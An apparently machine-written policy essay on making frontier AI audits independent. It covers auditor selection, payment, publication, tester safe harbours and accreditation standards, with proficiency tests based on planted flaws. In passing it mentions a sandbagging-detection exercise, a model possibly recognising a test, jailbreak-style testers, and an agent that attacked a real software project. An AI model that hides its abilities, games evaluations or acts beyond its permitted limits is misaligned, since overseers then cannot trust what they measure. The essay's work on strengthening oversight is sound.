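The company still hires and pays its auditor, and can keep the same firm for decades. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the law.

The PCAOB inspects how well audit firms do their work under these rules. Its inspectors mark an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The company's accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46 percent of audits in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The rate among all audits is probably lower, since inspectors concentrate on risky ones.

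The Big Four firms, which audit companies worth about 80 percent of the US stock market, did better. Their deficiency rate fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34 and 33 percent in 2025. Auditors of brokerage firms did worst, with faults in 66 percent of inspected audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

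The Big Four's sudden improvement may reflect changes at the inspector more than better auditing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if the earlier trend had continued. The odds of a fall from 20 to 8 percent by chance alone were about 1 in 14,000. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Audit firms can challenge a draft inspection report before publication, and the board can remove findings without telling the public. The post suggests that something like this happened, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

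Enforcement also weakened. *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (Cornerstone Research, 2026) reports that in 2025 the board completed 28 cases over audits before its chair left in July, and five afterwards. However, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October that the board's staff had seen continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. That is evidence of better auditing only if inspections were as strict as before.

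Sarbanes-Oxley had no comparison group, so nobody can say how bad audits would have been without it. It did make audit failures visible, because the PCAOB must publish a report on every inspection. But an AI law that copied the PCAOB would have the same weakness, which is that a government that can replace the board can soften the inspections. The White House has already done something similar with CAISI.

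### Fees and free computing

California's SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a company can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring them again. The market rate may also be too low to pay for an honest audit, as it was in Gujarat, because a company that only wants a clean report won't pay for thorough work.

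METR avoids the first problem by taking no payment for its assessments. But it does accept free computing, including roughly $400,000 worth from OpenAI for its investigation. That would be a large expense for a non-profit. AVERI, for example, plans to spend $13 million over two years on a staff of 14, so one such investigation would take about 6 percent of its annual budget. AVERI also accepts computing credits from frontier developers but refuses their cash.

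It is reasonable to treat credits differently from cash, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them and can usually spend them only on the developer's own models. But they still create dependence. In 2026, thieves stole a METR access key and used up credits that a developer had provided free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that the $600,000 was the commercial value of the credits, not a direct financial loss. A developer can become indispensable to an evaluator at low cost, because providing computing can cost the developer less than the list price the evaluator would otherwise have to pay.

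SB 813 directs the state agency to consider whether a verifier has any "operational" dependence on the company it assesses. The bill doesn't mention credits, so the agency will have to decide whether $400,000 of free computing counts.

OpenAI also had influence that didn't involve money. It limited the investigation's scope, redacted the report, and commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR made some edits in response to those comments. METR also admitted that it worried about discouraging future invitations, so refusing a fee did not make it fully independent.

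One reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted something closer to the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, with companies legally required to submit if they won't do so voluntarily.

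### Changing who chooses, pays and publishes

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Job offers; dependence on access |
| Pooled levy | Withholding fees or computing | Pressure from whoever controls the fund |
| Rotation | Long, cosy relationships | The next auditor's wish to please |
| Cooling-off period | Leniency in hope of a job | Offers after the period ends |
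| Protected publication | Suppression of bad findings | Self-censorship |
| Legal protection for testers | Lawsuits and closed accounts | Lack of money and deep access |

**Assignment** is the most promising change, because it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat and costs little. A random draw also makes it harder for the government to send a friendly auditor to an ally or a hostile one to an enemy. But an annual draw would be wasteful, since a new auditor might need months to understand a frontier laboratory. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning a client's business takes a lot of work.

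Developers could afford a levy that pays into a shared fund for audits. If five developers each had a $2 million audit every year and an inspector repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be about $12 million a year, or $2.4 million per developer. That is less than half a percent of revenue for any company covered by the Illinois law. The fund should also pay for computing, or developers should have to provide a fixed amount of it that they can't reduce after a bad report. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse could run the fund. A levy on public companies pays for most of the PCAOB, but the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and has cut it, so an AI law should set the amount of the levy by a formula.

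Rotating auditors looks like a weak safeguard by itself. In Gujarat, audit reports were unreliable even though firms were limited to three years with a factory, presumably because the next auditor also needed a reputation for leniency. Rotating only the lead partner, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, brings in someone new but leaves the firm with the same reason to keep the client.

**Cooling-off periods** are hard to impose in such a small field. California dropped a 12-month wait from AB 1405, its law on registering auditors. If auditors couldn't join any AI company for years, many talented people would never become auditors. A one-year ban that covered only the company an auditor had just audited would leave her free to work for its rivals. Virginia's original IVO bill would have barred members of the council that advised on licences from owning shares in AI companies and placed them under a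 one-year employment restriction. It would also have revoked the licence of any verifier that lost its independence from the AI industry as a whole, while SB 813 covers only independence from the company under assessment.

**Protected publication** means agreeing before the work starts on what the developer may remove and who settles disputes. METR got part of this protection, since OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms, and METR states on its opening page whether the redactions removed anything important. The suspicions about the PCAOB suggest that the auditor should also send a regulator both the first draft and the published version, so the regulator can see which findings were removed.

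### Protecting testers whom nobody hired

A tester with no ties to the developer may not have permission to test its model. If she opens an ordinary account and asks the model for help making a virus, she is probably breaking the company's rules. The company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract. If she gets past a technical barrier, US prosecutors might also consider charging her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under that act for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far it covers tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

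SB 813 gives these testers no protection. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims by victims of a catastrophe, but that wouldn't help an unlicensed researcher threatened by a developer.

A legal safe harbour would stop a developer from suing or banning testers who used only their own accounts, avoided harming outsiders, reported dangerous findings privately and gave the company a fixed time to respond before they published. For the most dangerous subjects, testers should also have to register with an independent body first, because a terrorist could otherwise claim to be doing research. The protection shouldn't cover reckless tests. UK AISI's exercise in July, in which a model attacked a real software project, showed that even professionals can lose control of an agent.

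A safe harbour would be valuable because outsiders find problems in models that are already on sale, as Goodhart Labs did within days of Fable 5.2's release. The safe harbour wouldn't give outsiders weights, internal records or money, so they couldn't replace a compliance auditor. But a hired auditor would find it harder to ignore a problem that an outsider could publish.

### What closeness to developers brings

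Developers have much of the knowledge that auditors need. OpenAI invited METR in while its own investigation was still under way, and provided extra data and unusually high rate limits. METR thinks involving outsiders this early is very valuable. An inspector with a court order might have received only what she asked for, without knowing what else to request.

People who have worked at AI companies also know where to look for problems. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, told Kahn that AVERI's donors from AI companies "know where the bodies are buried." A rule excluding everyone with such a background would leave mostly auditors who had never seen a frontier model trained.

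Evaluators can still criticize a company they work closely with. METR relies on Anthropic for access, but it publicly reported that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its staff survey. However, the public sees only the investigations that companies allow. A developer that expected a damning report could choose not to invite anyone, so METR's record can't show how voluntary access works with the least cooperative companies.

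A regulator could keep most of these benefits by letting experienced people work closely with developers, but not letting developers choose the auditor, control the fee or make the final edit to the report. The Gujarat results make this more plausible, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when factories could no longer choose or pay them.

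## What should accreditation standards require?

An accreditor should require AI auditors to find flaws it has planted, and should forbid them to vouch for promises they could not check. The most advanced accreditation scheme for AI instead covers firms that certify how companies manage their AI, but a company can have sound written procedures and still sell an unsafe model.

### How accreditation works elsewhere

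A British laboratory that wants accreditation to test drinking water for lead applies to UKAS, the national accreditation body. Assessors read the laboratory's procedures, check its staff's training and watch them run a test. The laboratory also measures samples whose lead content somebody else already knows. If it does well, UKAS accredits it for that test only, not for others such as detecting bacteria. Assessors return regularly, and UKAS can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the work gets worse.

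International standards tell the assessors what to look for. Four of them could apply to AI auditors:

| Standard | Who must meet it | What the accreditor checks | Who might need it in the virus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Valid methods, known uncertainty, reliable results | A laboratory that measures the 97 percent refusal rate |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Competent, impartial judgement of whether something meets requirements | A team that judges whether the company followed its release rules |
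| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certifiers | Enough evidence for each certificate, and a final decision by someone who didn't do the evaluation | A firm that certifies one version of the chatbot |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Enough knowledge of AI to judge a company's procedures | A firm that checks whether the company has a procedure for biological tests |

The first three standards apply to any industry. A compliance audit of a safety framework is probably closest to inspection, because inspectors may rely on professional judgement where no exact measurement exists.

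An accreditor could use ISO/IEC 17025 for refusal tests if someone first developed a valid method. Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can apply a method perfectly even when the method doesn't support the claim. For example, a laboratory might send 500 polite requests in English without error and still learn little about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

### What a management certificate leaves out

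ISO/IEC 42006 applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Certification usefully requires a company to have an AI policy, a risk assessment, an assessment of its systems' effects on people, and a process for improving all of these. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a certified company must at least have documented that its system takes actions.

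The developer in the virus example could get this certificate because it has a policy on biological tests, recorded the 97 percent result, and has a plan to do better. The certifier would check those procedures but would not need to send the model any requests. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI that controls physical machines such as robotaxis, also states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a system in use.

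*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product. It also proposes extending to AI the international networks through which countries recognise each other's accreditations. The product certificate would fill much of the gap, but it requires a product standard, and there is no agreed limit on how many requests about dangerous viruses a model may answer.

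UKAS's accreditation pilot covers only the management certificate. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were close to finishing the pilot, including the British Standards Institution's certification arm and Schellman, and twelve more had applied. UKAS was observing certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. These observations are a real test of the certifiers, but they can't show whether the certifiers would notice a dangerous model.

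### What evaluators and governments have tried

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), comes closer to what a model audit needs. Its first version dates from December 2025, and the evaluators wrote it themselves. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research organisation RAND.

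SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says it follows the standard by asking developers for the model in nearly the form customers will use, and also for a version without safety filters or safety training. It chooses its own methods and controls its public report. Developers may flag confidential information for redaction but may not remove unfavourable results. SecureBio also discloses who paid and says publicly if it had too little access to judge something.

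These rules govern an evaluator's conduct but don't cover how to measure whether a model can help someone make a virus, so an evaluator could obey all of them and still write a bad test. Also, no accreditor checks whether evaluators obey the rules.

The UK government decided it was too early to accredit firms that check AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares accreditation with two other ways to improve the quality of these firms, certifying individual professionals and certifying particular methods such as bias audits. The government chose to start with individuals because the firms' services vary so much that common requirements would be hard to write, and because few suitable standards exist. It found that some people already hold certificates in AI assurance, but that no UKAS-accredited organisation had issued any.

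A consortium is now supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills the work requires, and set out what information auditors need from their clients. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on training and certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and UK AISI work on measurement.

### The case for waiting

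The Business Software Alliance warned California that designating auditors now could favour particular methods and benchmarks before anyone knows which are best. The UK government similarly worries that certifying an auditing method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and that the auditor might then hesitate to improve it.

Certification can also be slow. The roadmap cites a survey that found approval took six months to a year on average under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Leading AI laboratories release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a laboratory could release three to six models while an auditor waited for approval of one method.

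AI evaluation methods are immature. In August 2026, NIST had only a first public draft of its guide to designing AI evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, published best practices in July, but only for automated tests by third parties.

A bad standard can do harm too. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota et al., 2026) compared a standard for auditing software that American courts use to interpret DNA samples with five audit reports. It found many gaps between what the standard was supposed to achieve and what it let auditors do. For example, the standard's writers expected audits to restrict the use of the software wherever it had failed, but the standard did not ensure this. Jin and colleagues warn that a poor standard can lend credibility to a poor system. A defendant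 might find it harder to challenge bad software once it had passed an official audit.

These are good reasons not to fix a list of approved tests, but they don't justify delaying rules about conduct. An auditor who never saw a model's reasoning should disclose that, even if nobody yet knows the best way to analyse it. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose approving auditors in stages. The accreditor would start with what it can check now, such as expertise and record-keeping, and add validated methods as they appear. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, also calls for evaluation practice to develop in parallel with longer-term standards in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025).

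An accreditor can test auditors' competence without approving any method. It can give them a model with a known flaw, let them choose how to look for it, and check who finds it.

### A proposed set of requirements

#### Find planted flaws

Many industries rely on auditor training. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) notes that outside auditors working under US aviation certification must complete a course on the aerospace industry's quality standard. By contrast, over half of the AI auditing documents the paper reviewed didn't specify who the auditor should be.

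Completing a course doesn't show that an auditor will find a problem. Forensic laboratories also use proficiency tests, in which the organisation setting the test knows the right answer and the person taking it does not. Kalkar and colleagues want AI evaluators to take such tests too, and suggest hiding some among the evaluators' ordinary work so that evaluators can't make a special effort. ISO/IEC 17043 already sets rules for organisations that run proficiency tests.

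An accreditor could test an applicant on 20 models, ten with planted flaws and ten without. The test needs the clean models because an auditor who accused every model would catch every flaw. In UK AISI's sandbagging exercise, the investigators wrongly suspected all three honest models.

If the applicant must find at least eight of the ten flaws, and has the same chance *p* of finding each one, the chance of passing this part is

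P(pass) = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

An auditor who finds 90 percent of such flaws would pass 93 percent of the time, and one who finds half would pass 5 percent of the time. If there were only three flaws and the applicant had to find them all, those pass rates would be 73 and 13 percent. A test that small would reject many good auditors and still let in some bad ones.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a company that tested its verification tool in 2,940 evaluations with four types of fault and reported how well the tool detected each type. The tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases, but by the rule of three, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5 percent. The company also evaluated its own tool, which an accreditor would prevent.

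The main objection is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. How hard they are to find depends heavily on how researchers plant them, as the experiments with hidden quirks showed, and auditors might learn to recognise the accreditor's usual methods. Passing should therefore be a minimum requirement. Failing is stronger evidence than passing, since an auditor who can't find a planted flaw probably won't do better with an unknown one.

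Time is another difficulty. The UK AISI investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models, and at that rate 20 models would take one person almost six months. The accreditor should therefore put some of the flaws in documents. For example, it could invent a company whose records show that it tested one version of a model and released another. A competent auditor might find this in a day.

Accreditation should cover only the kinds of work for which the applicant has passed an assessment. The original IVO bill in the Virginia General Assembly had a similar rule, and would have licensed a verifier only for the risks that its plan adequately addressed. Brundage and colleagues also want several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities. Few firms would qualify for everything at first, so most audits would need a team of specialists.

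#### Match the access to each claim

Before an audit starts, the auditor should write down each promise she will check and the evidence she needs. Kalkar and colleagues call this a pre-evaluation plan. She could change the plan later but would have to explain why. Her report would separate the planned tests from those she added, so she couldn't run ten tests and report only the most flattering result.

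The accreditor would set the minimum access required for each type of claim, along the lines of the earlier table. For example, it should reject an auditor's plan to check through an API whether the head of safety approved a release.

An accreditor has power over auditors but not over developers. A developer that dislikes the minimum access requirement can hire an unaccredited auditor, which Illinois allows. To prevent this, the law would have to require developers to hire accredited auditors and grant the access those auditors need. Even without such a law, the minimum helps an honest auditor negotiate, because she can tell the client that she would lose her accreditation if she accepted less access.

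Developers will sometimes have good security reasons to refuse a request. In those cases, Kalkar and colleagues would let the developer propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

#### Withhold an opinion when evidence is missing

Financial auditors can issue four kinds of opinion. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair, and a qualified one means they are fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to decide disclaims an opinion.

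AI auditors need the same choices. Suppose the developer's framework contains ten promises, and the auditor finds that the company kept eight and broke the one about 99 percent refusals. She can't check the tenth because the company refuses to show her who has copied the model's weights. She should report all ten results separately and withhold an overall opinion, because theft of the weights could matter more than everything she checked. If the missing evidence were one employee's training record, a qualified opinion would be enough.

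The company might instead hire her to check only refusals and release approvals. Such a limited-scope audit is acceptable if its title and summary state that the scope is limited. Otherwise the company could advertise a check of two promises as an audit of its whole framework.

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* suggests building on ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims outside financial accounts. The standard already requires auditors to qualify or disclaim their conclusions if they lack important evidence. BABL AI sells audits and would benefit from wider use of the standard, but it admits that ISAE 3000 isn't enough for AI by itself.

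Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to be able to report insufficient evidence so that companies can't pass by withholding information. But if the law only requires an audit, a company could still comply with a report that reaches no conclusion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally refuses annual accounts when the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. An AI regulator should likewise reject inconclusive audits and give the company a deadline to produce the evidence.

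#### Stay independent

AEF-1 already bars fees that depend on the result. Following the forum's guidance, Kalkar and colleagues would also exclude evaluators from an audit if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the client. They would ban audit firms from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess, since a firm that had designed a developer's virus filter, for example, would be judging its own work. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

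A complete ban on advice could make developers less cooperative, because advice is a large part of what they get from outside testers. For example, OpenAI improved its safeguards because UK AISI told it how they failed. The accreditor should let an auditor describe a flaw and what evidence would show that the company had fixed it, but should not let the auditor sell the company the fix.

Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluators and developers' staff know each other socially and think alike about AI risk. Accreditation rules can't do much about friendships, though a team with members from several professions would probably question more assumptions. An accreditor also can't remove the pressure on an auditor whose client chooses and pays her. That requires changing how auditors are assigned and paid, which worked in Gujarat.

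#### Protect what the developer shares

Kalkar and colleagues want the accreditor to check an auditor's computers, premises and staff before she receives sensitive material, and to withdraw approval if she mishandles it. The checks should depend on what she will hold, so an auditor who works only in the developer's offices doesn't need secure storage for model weights.

Strict security requirements could still exclude universities and small non-profits. A developer can cover some of the cost by lending auditors secure laptops and logging the auditors' activity, both of which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests as precautions. But a developer that owns the laptop might read the auditor's notes, and the same paper warns that too much control over notes and records could undermine an auditor's independence. To reduce these risks, a neutral organisation could keep an encrypted copy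 of the notes that neither the developer nor the auditor could alter or delete alone.

#### State methods and uncertainty

An audit report should say which version of the model the auditor tested, with what tools, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nearly the same items. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, adds the purpose of the test and the type of user it represents. A developer, a government and an evaluator like SecureBio all want similar disclosures, so an accreditor has little reason to delay requiring them.

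Small technical choices can decide the result of a test. Suppose the auditor's software saves only the first 50 words of each answer. The model might begin with a long warning and then explain how to make a virus, and the software would count this as a refusal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) applied a six-point check for hidden problems of this general kind to their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, and none of their results was solid enough to count as confirmed. The study is small, but it shows why a reader can't judge a refusal rate from the number alone.

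The report should also state the uncertainty. In the virus example, it should say that the 97 percent figure is based on 500 requests and has a likely range of 95.1 to 98.2 percent. It should add that this range doesn't account for attackers who use different wording, or for the possibility that the model recognised the test.

So much detail could let developers train their models to pass and help attackers learn what works. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private and gives developers only overall scores, so that they can't train on particular tasks. The accreditor should see everything, including the private questions, while the public should get a description of the methods. Developers need some examples of failures in order to fix them, but auditors can take these from a set they won't use again.

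#### Inspect, suspend and hold liable

An accreditor should keep checking auditors after it approves them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that it review a random sample of audits, the most consequential audits, and any that prompt credible complaints. If an audit's conclusions lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the work at her own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the accreditor would bar her from new assignments while it reviewed her approval.

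Such a pause is a more believable threat than permanent removal when there are only a few auditors, because audits already under way can continue. But even a pause could leave a developer with nobody to hire, so the accreditor should publish its reasons for each decision. Outsiders could then see whether it is being lenient because it needs the auditor.

Virginia's original bill would have revoked a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, which seems sensible. It would also have revoked the licence if a verified model caused the kind of harm the verifier had set out to prevent, although the state could have given the verifier a chance to correct the problem. This second rule would punish some auditors for bad luck. An auditor who correctly judged a risk to be very small could lose her licence after an accident, while a careless competitor kept his because nothing had happened yet.

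Suspension also doesn't compensate the victims of a bad audit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts that an auditor had carelessly approved. New York's highest court decided that the auditor generally wasn't liable to such outsiders for carelessness, though it could be liable for fraud, because otherwise one mistake could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from strangers. An AI auditor could face far larger claims, which helps explain the near-total immunity in the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

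Brundage and colleagues prefer to protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving victims with no one to hold liable. One way would be to make auditors liable for careless work up to a fixed multiple of their fee, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. If the multiple were ten, victims could recover up to $10 million for a careless $1 million audit. The cap would not apply to an auditor who knowingly signed a false report.

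Ten is a guess, and it would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. Even this much liability might lead auditors to fill their reports with disclaimers, or lead insurers to refuse coverage because they have so few past claims to price it from. But an auditor with nothing to lose except future business has too little reason to be careful, especially if she plans to leave the field.

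### One applicant

Suppose a firm, Larkfield Assurance, applies to audit frontier developers. Its staff are highly qualified and have years of experience attacking chatbots. It charges a market rate regardless of what it finds and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It offers to check a developer's whole safety framework in four weeks, using an API and a folder of company policies.

| Requirement | What Larkfield does | Under SB 813's listed criteria | Under these requirements |
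|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Finds all five planted flaws in refusals, but none of five in hidden abilities and company records | Passes on its qualifications | Fails, except for refusal tests |
| Access | Uses an API and policies to judge every promise | Passes; no minimum | Fails |
| Missing evidence | Reports only "compliant" or "non-compliant" | Passes; no rule on opinions | Fails |
| Independence | Has a separate team that sells safety advice to the same clients | Probably passes if it manages the conflict | Fails |
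| Security | Vets its staff, protects its accounts and never holds weights | Passes | Passes |
| Reports | Gives a refusal rate without the number of requests | Passes; no rule on uncertainty | Fails |
| Inspection and liability | Keeps good records, but its contracts exclude all liability | Passes | Fails |

Larkfield would pass if California's agency adopted only the criteria that GovBuddy reproduces from SB 813. The agency could write stricter ones, and it must set up procedures for suspending a verifier whose conduct casts doubt on its competence. From 2029, AB 1405 would require Larkfield to disclose important gaps in its evidence when checking compliance with state law. But Larkfield could still give a developer a favourable finding about records it had never examined.

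Larkfield could correct its contracts and report template within weeks, and stop selling advice to audit clients. Learning to investigate company records and hidden abilities would take much longer. In the meantime, the accreditor could approve it for refusal tests under another firm's lead auditor. Larkfield's success in finding all five flaws was probably not luck, since an auditor who usually found only half of such flaws would have about a 3 percent chance of doing the same.
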